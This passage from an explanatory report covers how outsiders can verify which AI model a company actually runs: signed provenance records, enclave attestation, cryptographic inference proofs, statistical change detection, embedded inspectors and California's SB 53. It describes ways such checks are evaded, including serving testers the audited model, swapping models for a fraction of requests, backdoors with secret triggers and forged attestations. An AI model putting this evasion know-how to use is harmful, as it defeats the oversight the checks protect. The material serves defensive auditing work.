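Software engineers have a standard format for such statements, called in-toto. Another standard, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), specifies what a statement about a build should contain and grades how hard it is to forge. At the first level, the statement only has to exist. At the second, the service that ran the build signs it. At the third, the service must also keep its signing key from the people whose builds it runs, so an employee who controls a build can't sign a false account of it.

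The statement contains the digest of these weights, so nobody can attach it to other weights. Like any signed claim, it could still be false if the operator of the training cluster lied.

A company that downloads models can check these statements automatically. Tan and colleagues propose an admission gate in which software verifies the signatures and provenance statements, rejects unsafe file formats and scans the accompanying code. The software then allows, quarantines or blocks the model, and records why.

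In their example, a team downloads a model from a public website. The model is unsigned, and its file format can run code as soon as a program opens it. The gate quarantines the model and lists possible fixes, such as a signature or a safer format. The company may also open the model on an isolated computer, and if the model tries to contact an unknown server, the gate blocks it.

Tan and colleagues plan to test the design on a reconstructed attack, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined every model would have perfect coverage, so their planned count of false alarms on clean models is just as important. They accept that a subtle backdoor could get through. A developer who deliberately trained one into a model could still supply every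 signature the gate requires.

### Training records backed by hardware

A security chip can make it harder for the operator to lie about the training. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a system that the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security demonstrated in July 2024. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module, a chip found in most servers that can store measurements and sign them with a key that never leaves the chip.

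As the server starts, the system hashes each piece of software before running it, beginning with the firmware. The chip combines each digest with the value it already holds:

new value = H(old value, new digest)

Software can add to this value but can't set it to a chosen number, so a changed operating system produces a different final value. AICert then adds digests of the training code, the data and the finished weights, and the chip signs the result. A verifier who knows the expected digests can confirm that a computer running this software turned these inputs into these weights.

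The verifier no longer has to rely on the developer's word, but has to trust the chip's maker and the cloud company that runs the server. The demonstration ran on Microsoft's cloud, covered only fine-tuning on public data, and had not been independently audited.

Aguirre and Millet also overstate what the training record proves. They write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors. The record proves only which data was used, so someone has to examine the data to establish either point. Later in the same article, they acknowledge that the project had not yet addressed detecting poisoned models and datasets. A training record also can't prove that the developer's servers are using the resulting weights.

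Records are also useful for smaller steps, such as compressing a model. Some compression methods use a sample of text to decide how to round the model's weights. Singh compared two such methods, changing only the random choice of sample, and in five of eight comparisons this changed which method scored higher. A provenance statement for a compressed model should therefore include the digest of the sample.

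### Four things to fix before rerunning a test

Repeating an evaluation costs far less than repeating a training run. A second tester needs the same model, tasks, settings and scoring code, and each is easy to get wrong.

Singh found 36 comparisons in public evaluation records in which the original and the compressed model had answered none of the same questions. Readers could not have known this from the two scores alone. For the rest of the analysis, Singh hashed the complete prompt for every question and compared two models' answers only where the hashes matched.

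A testing program can change a setting without the tester choosing it. The program that Singh used automatically moved worked examples into separate turns of the conversation whenever another option was on. On 200 mathematics problems, this setting lowered a model's accuracy from 57.5 to 51.5 percent and changed whether the answer was right on 48 of them. A tester who records only the options they typed will miss a default like this, so the program should save every setting it used.

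### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Even with all four things fixed, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Testers usually try to prevent this by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the program picks each token, and at zero the program always picks the most probable one.

In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines sent a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, as Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) recounts. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

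As in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, rounding is part of the cause. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's forum, gives an extreme example. Here 10²⁰ is so large that adding 0.1 to it makes no difference after rounding:

```
(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1
```

In a passage that Willison quotes, Thinking Machines explains that the order of additions varies mainly because of the server's load. Many engineers had thought it varied because a graphics processor does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, but the company showed that this is usually not the reason.

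When the server is busy, it handles more users' requests in each batch, and the software splits the model's long sums differently to keep the processor fully occupied. This changes the order of the additions, which can change the answer. The auditor's result for Assistant 4 could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix loses some of the speed gained by adapting to the load. In the company's timing test, generating 1,000 answers with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 60 percent longer. By March 2026, Morph, which sells a code-editing model, reported an overhead of about 34 percent for full determinism.

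According to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, the fix also helps developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers. Training is more stable when the software that generates the answers and the software that updates the weights calculate exactly the same probabilities. Developers may therefore adopt the fix for their own reasons. A deterministic model can still give the same wrong answer every time, although the slides conclude that the fix makes language models "fully deterministic and reliable".

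The fix removes the effect of other users' requests, but a different type of processor or a new software version can still change the rounding. A tester who wants identical answers has to match those too.

### How much difference chance explains

When the conditions match exactly, a second tester can require exact repetition. The first tester publishes a digest of all the answers, and the second compares it with a digest of their own. A mismatch shows that something in the test differed, however small. Exact repetition is practical for a downloaded model on known hardware. Customers of a commercial service can't control the batch size or the processor, so they usually have to settle for statistical repetition, which means checking whether the difference between two scores is small enough to be due to chance.

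Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 tasks (80 percent), and a second tester gets 390 (78 percent) on the same tasks with the same settings. The expected difference depends on *d*, the share of tasks whose result changes between two runs of the same model. If earlier repeats put *d* at 10 percent, about 50 tasks should change. About half of these should go from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, but the split is rarely exactly even.

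```
standard deviation = √(d / n) = √(0.10 / 500) = 1.4 points

95 percent range   = 1.96 × 1.4 = about 2.8 points either way
```

That is 14 tasks, so chance could easily explain a drop of 10, but a drop of 20 would need another explanation, such as a changed model or a different setting.

If the second tester had used 500 new tasks of the same kind, chance would produce larger differences, because one set might happen to be easier. The standard deviation of the difference would be √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 2.5 points, where *p* is the model's accuracy, and the range would be about 5 points either way. Someone who applied this wider range to a rerun on the same tasks would wrongly dismiss the drop of 20 as chance.

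Statistical repetition can also miss a real change. If the provider had switched to a model that was truly 2 points worse, a single rerun would still fall within the 2.8-point range about 71 percent of the time. If the testers ran the test ten times each and compared the averages, the range would shrink to about 0.9 points, and the worse model would pass less than 1 percent of the time. Repeats reduce only the variation between runs, not errors from faulty tasks in the suite.

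### What testers leave out

To calculate *d*, the second tester needs to know which tasks the model solved in each run, not just the total. In Singh's audit of 16 compression claims, none of the sources had published per-question results for the tasks behind the claim, though three had done so for other tasks. A file of these results for a few thousand questions takes up only a few megabytes, and without it outsiders can't check the arithmetic or see which answers changed. If the file also included the model's answers, they could apply a different scoring rule without rerunning the model.

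When answers are too dangerous to publish, as they might be for Suite 2, the auditor could publish a pass or fail for each of the 400 requests and a sealed digest of each answer. The auditor could then show the answers to a regulator.

Copyright prevented Singh from republishing the documents in the audit, so the audit provides their addresses, their digests and a program that downloads them again. Singh downloaded all 17 original documents again on July 31, 2026, and 15 matched their earlier digests. One of the other two was a Meta blog post whose bytes changed slightly with each download, even seconds apart. The other had no digest that predated its archived copy, so Singh could not confirm that copy independently.

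One part of the audit, extracting claims from the documents, can't be rerun because Singh used AI agents for it and did not record the model's exact name, the instructions or the settings. Readers can still compare the extracted claims with the sources. Singh acknowledges this limitation and recommends logging those details in future studies.

The audit also shows why an exact rerun can miss mistakes. To check a large collection of model comparisons, Singh wrote new code from the written plan instead of rerunning the original program. All 262 values that the new code recalculated were correct, but Singh found that the original program had wrongly left out hundreds of comparisons. Rerunning that program would have given the same numbers and left out the same comparisons. The correction raised the number of comparisons analyzed from 1,254 to 1,807, and Singh published both versions.

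## Checking that the running system is the recorded one

A successful rerun can confirm that the auditor counted Assistant 4's refusals correctly in March, but it can't show which model the public was using. A developer could log a complete manifest, keep every file it lists, and still run something else on its servers. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, call this the deployment integrity gap. They recall the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software behaved one way during tests and another in normal use. The gap can also arise by accident, for example when an engineer deploys the wrong version.

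Outsiders have four ways to check what is running:

| Check | What a good result shows | What the checker has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | A server loaded this software, model and prompt | The chip's maker, and whoever has physical access to the server | Special hardware and some speed |
| Cryptographic proof | This model produced this answer | The mathematics and the proof software | Tens of times the computing time of the answer |
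| Statistical tests | The answers resemble those of the expected model | That the company treats testers like other customers | Cents or dollars per test |
| Inspection by people | What the inspectors saw on the days they looked | The inspectors and the company's cooperation | Staff time and access to secrets |

### Hardware that reports what it loaded

AICert used a security chip to record a training run, and a similar method can record what a server loads to answer requests. Many recent processors can create an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), an area of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. An outsider can check an enclave in five steps:

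1. Measurement: the processor hashes the enclave's software as it loads. That software then hashes the weights and the prompt template before using them.
2. Challenge: the outsider sends a fresh random number, so that the company can't reuse an old report.
3. Report: the processor signs the digests and the random number with a key that its maker has certified. The signed report is called an attestation.
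4. Comparison: the outsider checks the signature and looks up the digests in a public log.
5. Connection: the report includes a public key created inside the enclave. The outsider encrypts requests with this key, so only that enclave can read them.

Without the last step, a company could show a report from one server and answer from another.

A report from one of Assistant 4's servers in June might look like this:

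```
inference code     sha256:c3380f...
weights            sha256:8e02b7...
prompt template    sha256:3cd915...
random number      5508214497...
enclave's key      b7f2e1...

SIGNED             with the processor's key
```

The weights match log entry 4, the retrained model from April, and the template matches entry 5. The outsider learns that the server is running logged artifacts and that they are not the ones the auditor tested in March. But the report doesn't cover the request filter, which runs on a different server. Somebody also has to read the enclave's source code and rebuild it, because the program could hash one weights file and use another.

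Apple has used attestation since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records the measurements of its server software in a public log, and an iPhone sends requests only to servers whose attestations match the log. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to inspect. Users still have to trust Apple's chips, since Apple designs the hardware that signs the attestations.

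*Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) reports that Tinfoil offers open-weight models in enclaves and ties a digest of the weights to the enclave's measurement. Because the weights are public, a customer can hash a downloaded copy and check that the service uses the same file.

### Connecting a test result to the live service

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link a test score to the answers users later receive. The developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted questions and scoring code, so neither sees the other's files. The enclave runs the test and logs a signed report that links the score to the digests of the model, questions and code. A second enclave, which serves the public, looks up the report and stops if its model's digest differs from the one in the report. Each answer comes with an attestation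 linking it to the prompt, the model and the score.

The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processor. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper also gives a ratio of 21.7 for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with graphics processors that support enclaves.

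The design also lets a developer compress a model inside an enclave, test the compressed copy and serve the original. The attestation proves that the copy was made from the original, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the copy's score is then a valid approximation for the original. That is too generous, because Kadadekar found that compression can change how often a model refuses harmful requests.

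*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to a science agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to keep its scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model. But an applicant who appeals wants to know that the agency used the same model and rubric for everyone.

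In this design, the agency logs a signed manifest with digests of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software when it adopts its policy. For each proposal, the enclave signs a bundle that contains:

- digests of the file the applicant submitted and of the cleaned text the model read
- digests of the complete model input and of the output
- the measurement of the model, rubric and prompt template
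- the time and the output itself

An appeals board can detect a switched rubric, an altered score or a proposal with a missing page by comparing the measurement with the manifest and the file's digest with that of the applicant's copy.

The cleaning step removes hidden instructions, such as white text telling the model to award full marks, and records what it found. It runs outside the enclave, so the board has to repeat it to check that it removed nothing else. The agency could also score a proposal five times and log only the result it preferred, unless the enclave numbers its runs. Bicakci describes a design but reports no measurements, and stresses that attestation can't show that a score was fair.

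### When the company owns the hardware

A signed report can be trusted only if the key in the processor stays secret. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could put an inexpensive device between its processor and memory and read or alter the encrypted data. In one attack, called TEE.fail, they extracted keys that let them forge attestations. Intel and AMD responded that their protections do not cover this kind of physical attack. Nvidia also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats its H100 processor should withstand, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

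Chip makers have fixed some faults. AMD released firmware updates against an earlier attack in which a memory module misreported its size. Because an attestation includes a measurement of the firmware, a checker can reject servers that lack the update.

The exclusion of physical attacks matters more for AI oversight than for most cloud computing. A bank that rents an enclave mainly worries about hackers and the cloud company's staff. An AI developer with its own data center has unlimited physical access to the machines meant to produce evidence about its conduct. A regulator could ask the developer to use servers in someone else's building. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that a forger would have to break all of it. But every enclave needs a copy of the weights, so breaking any one of them is enough to leak the weights.

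### Proving that a model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on a trusted chip. The developer publishes a sealed digest of the weights. Later, for one prompt and one answer, it proves that it knows weights that match the digest and that running the model with them on that prompt gives that answer. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

In outline, the developer's software turns the calculation into additions and multiplications of whole numbers and encodes the results of each step in polynomials. If every step is correct, certain polynomials are equal. If any step is wrong, they differ. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so the checker can compare them at one random point, chosen after the developer has committed to them:

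chance of missing an error ≤ *d* / number of possible points

For polynomials of degree one million and 2^124 possible points, the chance is about 1 in 2^104. The checker doesn't need to repeat the calculation or see the weights. The developer mixes random values into the polynomials so that no one can learn anything about the weights from the few results it reveals.

Scaramuzza and colleagues built a framework that manages such proofs for auditors. Its binding rule requires every proof to refer to a digest, H(*M*), of everything that defines the calculation, including the converted weights and the tables used for complicated functions. If the developer retrains or reconverts the model, H(*M*) changes and the old proofs no longer apply.

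The proof covers only a converted version of the model, which uses whole numbers instead of the usual floating-point numbers. Scaramuzza and colleagues report that conversion can introduce relative errors of up to 0.1 percent and tell auditors to check whether that is acceptable. Like rounding, such errors can change which word the model outputs when two are nearly tied.

Their framework also leaves the deployment gap open, because it produces proofs when an auditor asks for them. The developer could use the audited model for those proofs and another model for customers. Closing the gap requires that customers can get proofs of the answers they received.

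### What proofs cost in 2026

Proofs have become much faster, but in April 2026 Bicakci considered zero-knowledge proofs too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters. Scaramuzza and colleagues needed about 0.6 seconds to prove one result from a 110-parameter model, roughly 100,000 times as long as computing the result.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that by November, one graphics processor could prove in 92.5 seconds that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had computed a 4,096-token sequence. Producing the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens and costs about 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

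Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model's weights, so the system suits open-weight models. Another drawback is that the conversion changes the model's predictions. On a standard set of texts, the whole-number version's most probable next token matches the original's at 86.3 percent of positions. Converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they are usable, but a company would have to serve the converted version to customers for the proofs to apply to the answers they receive.

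Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg reports that it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. It processes about 111 tokens per second on one H100, in batches of 1,024-token passages. By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the passage. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than requiring each to be the most probable. FlashProve can't detect that the company cut a reply short, because the shortened reply passes as complete.

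Proofs can also cover test scores. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a protocol in which the developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test text, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. The developer then proves the score that those weights produce, without revealing the weights.

### Committing to every answer and checking a few

At 6.4 cents per proof, a service that handles a million requests a day would spend $64,000 a day to prove every request. Proving one request in a thousand would cost $64 a day. But if the developer knew in advance which requests the auditor would choose, it could use the recorded model only for those.

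Commit-and-audit methods avoid this. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes one for private models. The provider publishes a digest of its model. It sends each answer with a commitment to the scores the model gave to possible next tokens. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof only after receiving an answer and its commitment, so the provider can no longer change the record to pass the audit. The provider has to store only about 1 kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models.

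CommitLLM applies the same idea to open-weight models. The provider keeps using its normal graphics processors and software, records traces of its calculations, and opens them when a customer asks for an audit. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed CommitLLM with the company LambdaClass, reports that recording slows the service by 12 to 14 percent. Routine checks of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model take 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor, or 1.3 seconds for a 1,000-token answer.

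Committing takes little extra work because the provider only hashes results it has already computed. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) saves more time by committing to 192 tables of intermediate results instead of the entire calculation. But a commitment provides no evidence until someone audits it, and auditing a few answers provides little evidence about misconduct in a tiny share of the rest.

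### Comparing answers from outside

Attestation, proofs and commitments all need the company's cooperation. Without it, outsiders can still send requests and study the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as the statistical question of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution.

Suppose an auditor collects answers from a service and from a downloaded copy of the model it claims to use. The auditor counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, then calculates:

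difference = *a* + *b* − 2*c*

Here *a* is the average number of matches between two answers from the downloaded copy, *b* is the average between two from the service, and *c* is the average between one of each. If the copy and the service use the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the difference close to zero. If *a* and *b* are 12 but *c* is 8, the difference is 8. To see whether chance could explain that difference, the auditor shuffles the answers into two random groups many times and counts how often the groups differ by at least as much.

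With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent across the changes tried, which included compression and watermarking. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models, for less than $1 each. Compression or a software fault could also have changed a service's answers, so a flagged service was not necessarily dishonest.

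Later tests are cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token together with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages over repeated requests. In experiments, it could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks of one model would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

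The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. When they asked the providers about some of the earlier ones, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It also works only where the provider returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, 23 percent of the reachable services did.

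*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), presents a method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts whose answers are almost equally likely to begin with either of two tokens, so even a small change to the model shifts how often each appears. The method costs about one-thirtieth as much as existing ones.

When the weights are secret, an outsider has no independent copy to compare with the running system. The auditor could save Assistant 4's answers in March and compare them with new ones in June. This would probably reveal the retraining, but if the developer had already been serving the wrong model in March, the answers could match perfectly.

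### Why rare changes escape

A failed test is better evidence of a mismatch than a passed test is of a match. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing on unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave statistically different answers from OpenAI's. According to the study, a pass doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the right model, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

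A provider can also use a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) simulated a provider that did this for 10 percent of requests. An honest provider may use different sampling settings or add a default system prompt, so a fair test has to allow for these differences. When an adapted version of model equality testing did so, it never detected the substitution with 200 requests.

API-TAIL does better by measuring how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It first adjusts for shifts that affect all the answers, then counts the answers that are still very surprising. It caught the 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, it never caught the substitution, even with 400 requests. Because it treats a default system prompt as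 legitimate, it may also pass a service whose prompt has changed in a way that matters to an auditor.

Changes to very few requests are harder still. Anthropic estimated that the invisible safeguards in Claude Fable 5 would affect 0.03 percent of traffic. If a tester sends 200 typical requests, the chance that even one of them triggers such a safeguard is

1 − 0.9997^200 = about 6 percent

One weaker answer among 200 would then look like ordinary variation. Testers who suspect a particular topic can send many requests about it, but they are unlikely to guess a secret phrase that triggers a backdoor. A company could also recognize the testers' accounts and give them the recorded model.

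*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a public monitoring system that concentrates on sensitive topics. The system uses fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. About every two weeks, it asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the pages and records which ones they refuse. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more pages related to Israel, and in early September, GPT-5 began to refuse content about medication abortion, though OpenAI had announced neither change.

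These results show that behavior changed, which suggests but doesn't prove that OpenAI had changed its policy. The measurement is also noisy. In the first round, the length of the text was a stated reason in 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals. The program detects refusals by looking for phrases that the researchers found in each model's first round, so it could miss a refusal in new wording. Dai and colleagues present the findings as a starting point for journalists and other researchers to investigate.

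### Inspectors inside the company

An inspector inside the company could ask what had changed and look at the servers. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared the six to resident bank examiners. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

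In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four outside organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These terms don't settle whether anyone will confirm which model and prompt are in production. Employee-like access might make this possible for METR at Anthropic, but many employees of a large company can't see its production servers. At OpenAI the answer depends on each assessor's scope. An agreement could remove the doubt by giving inspectors the right to:

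- choose production servers at random and hash the weights they have loaded
- send requests from ordinary accounts and see the rendered prompt for each one
- read the rules that route requests, filter them or alter the model's answers
- publish whether the digests match the log, even if the details stay secret

The third right covers changes that statistical tests would probably miss. An inspector who read the rules for Fable 5 could have found the invisible safeguard without triggering it. Human inspectors can also notice a component that nobody thought to list in the manifest. But an inspection doesn't show what the servers run the next day, and a dishonest company could prepare a few servers for inspectors to see. Choosing servers at random and visiting repeatedly make this harder, and attestation could cover the time between visits.

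### A digest in the model's name

One proposal combines several of these checks. A developer would include a digest in the name of every model it deploys, record its safety tests inside an enclave, and place a copy of the model in escrow for later release. Once the copy is released, anyone could rerun the tests on the same files.

The easiest step would be for the developer to add a digest to the model's name, as in "assistant-4@sha256:41d09c…", much as Docker users write a tag and a digest together. The digest should cover the whole manifest, since the same weights can behave differently with another prompt or filter. A server can print any name, so at first the digest would only be a more precise claim about which system is running. But a customer could save it with each answer, and the developer couldn't later say that "Assistant 4" had meant a different model.

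Recording tests in an enclave is already feasible for some models. Schnabl's prototype recorded tests of a small model, and Google's pilot in August 2026 ran a Gemini model on confidential questions in protected hardware. The record would include the complete transcripts, the digests of the inputs, a run number and an attestation. Models spread across many processors need enclaves that cover all the processors, and in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of such support as a limitation.

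Escrow requires a lot of trust, though little new technology. Whoever holds the weights of a leading model becomes a target for thieves. The proposal is to release a model once public models exceed it on every risk the developer tracks, and someone independent would have to decide when that has happened. If public models never reach that point, the model may never be released.

Once the weights are public, customers who saved their requests and answers could run the released model with the recorded prompt, settings and random seed to see whether it gives the same answers. This works only if the original service used deterministic calculations, which currently make it slower, and if customers kept everything the model received. If a developer secretly served a cheaper model in 2026, customers might find thousands of mismatches a few years later. Until the weights are released, auditors could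 ask for cryptographic proofs of selected answers, which are already affordable for a sample but still too expensive for every request.

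## Writing promises and laws that point to a fixed text

A technical check can show that a developer's document or server doesn't match a recorded digest. Whether the mismatch breaks a promise depends on the promise's wording. Suppose a hospital's contract requires the developer of Assistant 4 to "comply with Policy 3". One lawyer could read this as a fixed reference to one stated text, here the March policy with its 95 percent pass mark. Another could read it as a floating reference, meaning whatever Policy 3 says at the time.

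Under the floating reading, the developer can relax its duty to the hospital by editing its own policy. The fixed reading prevents this, but it leaves the hospital relying on the March text years later, even if everyone has since agreed that the text was too weak.

### How US agencies refer to outside documents

US federal agencies have dealt with this choice for decades. A safety regulation for toys or pipelines often requires companies to follow a technical standard that a private organization wrote. The agency names the standard in the regulation instead of reprinting it, and this gives the standard the force of law. This is called incorporation by reference, and the reference has to be fixed. *Incorporation by Reference* (2015), Part 51 of the Code of Federal Regulations, limits it to "the edition of the publication that is approved" and excludes later revisions.

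*What is the proper language of incorporation?*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an agency that incorporates a standard by reference to give its title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. Many standards have a year in their number, as in "ASTM F1234-12", but the Office of the Federal Register's *IBR Handbook* (2018) tells agencies to add the full date as well. The agency also files a copy with the Office, which later passes it to the National Archives as a permanent record. Anyone who suspects that a publisher has altered an old edition can compare it with the filed copy.

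The 2018 handbook, since replaced by a newer edition, also ruled out websites with dynamically generated content. OpenAI's page about its Frontier Governance Framework would probably not have qualified, because its text changed in September when a list of related links changed.

Two further limits are relevant to AI policies. Agencies normally can't incorporate documents they wrote themselves and must print them in full instead. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) explains that the official record of regulations could otherwise become "a mere index to material published elsewhere". The Office also approves only the document that the regulation names and doesn't review other documents cited in it. Policy 3 has the same weakness because it relies on Suite 2, so the test questions can change even when the reference to the policy is fixed.

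### Why the reference is fixed, and what that costs

Bremer (2013) gives several reasons for the rule. Companies can find out what the law requires on any given date. The agency also keeps control, since the next edition of a good standard may be worse and somebody accountable should judge it before it becomes law. If new editions applied automatically, the public would lose its chance to comment on them, and the agency might unconstitutionally hand its power to a private organization.

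The disadvantage is that the law goes out of date, because an agency has to make a new rule to adopt each new edition, which takes a lot of work. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, complained that the standards in its rules soon became outdated and that employers then had trouble obtaining copies. One commenter told the Office of the Federal Register that two-thirds of incorporated standards dated from 1995 or earlier. The Office had tried reviewing every approval each year from 1979 to 1982, but stopped because the reviews were impractical and inefficient.

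Bremer recommends that agencies take part in writing the standards they use, so that they hear about revisions early. The federal energy regulator does this with the organization that sets business standards for gas and electricity companies, but it still has to adopt each new version by rule.

AI policies change much faster than toy standards. A law tied to version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would have been four versions behind in less than five months. Legislators therefore have good reason to prefer floating references for AI, provided people can still look up the text as it stood on a particular day.

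### California's floating reference

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a company's own safety framework legally binding. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025). If a developer breaks its framework, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

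The California law refers to whichever version of the developer's framework is current. A federal agency has to approve each new edition of an incorporated standard, but no California official approves a new framework. The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

Suppose Policy 3 is the developer's framework, and the company wants to release a new model that refuses 93 percent of the test requests.

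| Day | What the developer does | Pass mark on its website |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowers the pass mark from 95 to 90 percent | 95 |
| 10 | Releases the model | 95 |
| 30 | Publishes the new policy and a justification | 90 |

The model fails the old text and passes the new one, and SB 53 doesn't specify which one governed the release. The developer can argue that the new text applied from day 0. The law defines a framework as "documented" protocols, not published ones, and the 30-day deadline for publishing a modification seems to imply that the modification can already be in use. A critic can answer that the law requires developers to publish and follow the same framework, so the published text should bind them until they publish a replacement. Otherwise a company could release a model under a rule that no outsider had been able to read.

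The critic's reading fits the law's aim of transparency better, and the developer's fits the 30-day allowance better. A court could reasonably accept either.

Other provisions make the gap harder to exploit. By day 10, the developer must publish a transparency report on the new model that summarizes the risk assessments and other steps taken to fulfill the framework. If the developer writes in the report that the model met "our framework" while the website shows a pass mark of 95 percent, readers will believe something false. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The developer could avoid the problem by disclosing the new mark in the report, but the law doesn't require the report to identify a version of the framework.

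The framework must also describe how the developer updates it, so the company has to follow its own amendment procedure. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to publish a revision no later than the day it takes effect. If that promise is part of the framework that SB 53 covers, publishing on day 30 would meet the statutory deadline but still violate the framework. A company may have several such documents, as OpenAI now does with its Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework, so outsiders need to know which commitments are legally binding.

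### Old versions and modified models

A developer that redacts a document published under SB 53 must describe and justify the redaction, as far as confidentiality allows, and keep the redacted information for five years. The law doesn't require a sealed digest of that information, and the five-year rule doesn't cover anything else. Nothing in AGORA's copy of the law requires developers to keep superseded frameworks online, so on day 30 the company could overwrite the text that contains the 95 percent mark, and the public would have to rely on outside archives to read it.

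Developers also have to publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model. SB 53 doesn't define the phrase but requires each developer's framework to explain how the developer decides what qualifies. If two companies retrained their models in the same way, only one might have to report it. The law doesn't mention system prompts, so the line added to Prompt 7 in May, which told the model to trust users who say they are doctors, could make the service less safe without clearly counting as a modification of the model.

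The rules on incident reports contain a second floating reference. A state office may designate a federal law or guidance document that is at least as strict as California's own reporting rules, and developers may then follow that instead. If the federal rules later become weaker, the office must revoke the designation. Until it does, a developer that meets the weakened rules still counts as compliant. This lets California benefit from new federal rules without passing another law, but someone in the office has to notice when those rules change.

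The legislature could settle most of these questions with short additions requiring that modifications take effect only on publication, that each transparency report give the version and digest of the framework the developer applied, and that every old version stay online. Developers could still revise their frameworks.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents rather than California's 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In the timeline above, officials could receive a report on day 15 about an incident on day 12, while the website still showed the old pass mark. They would have to ask the developer which text it had been following.

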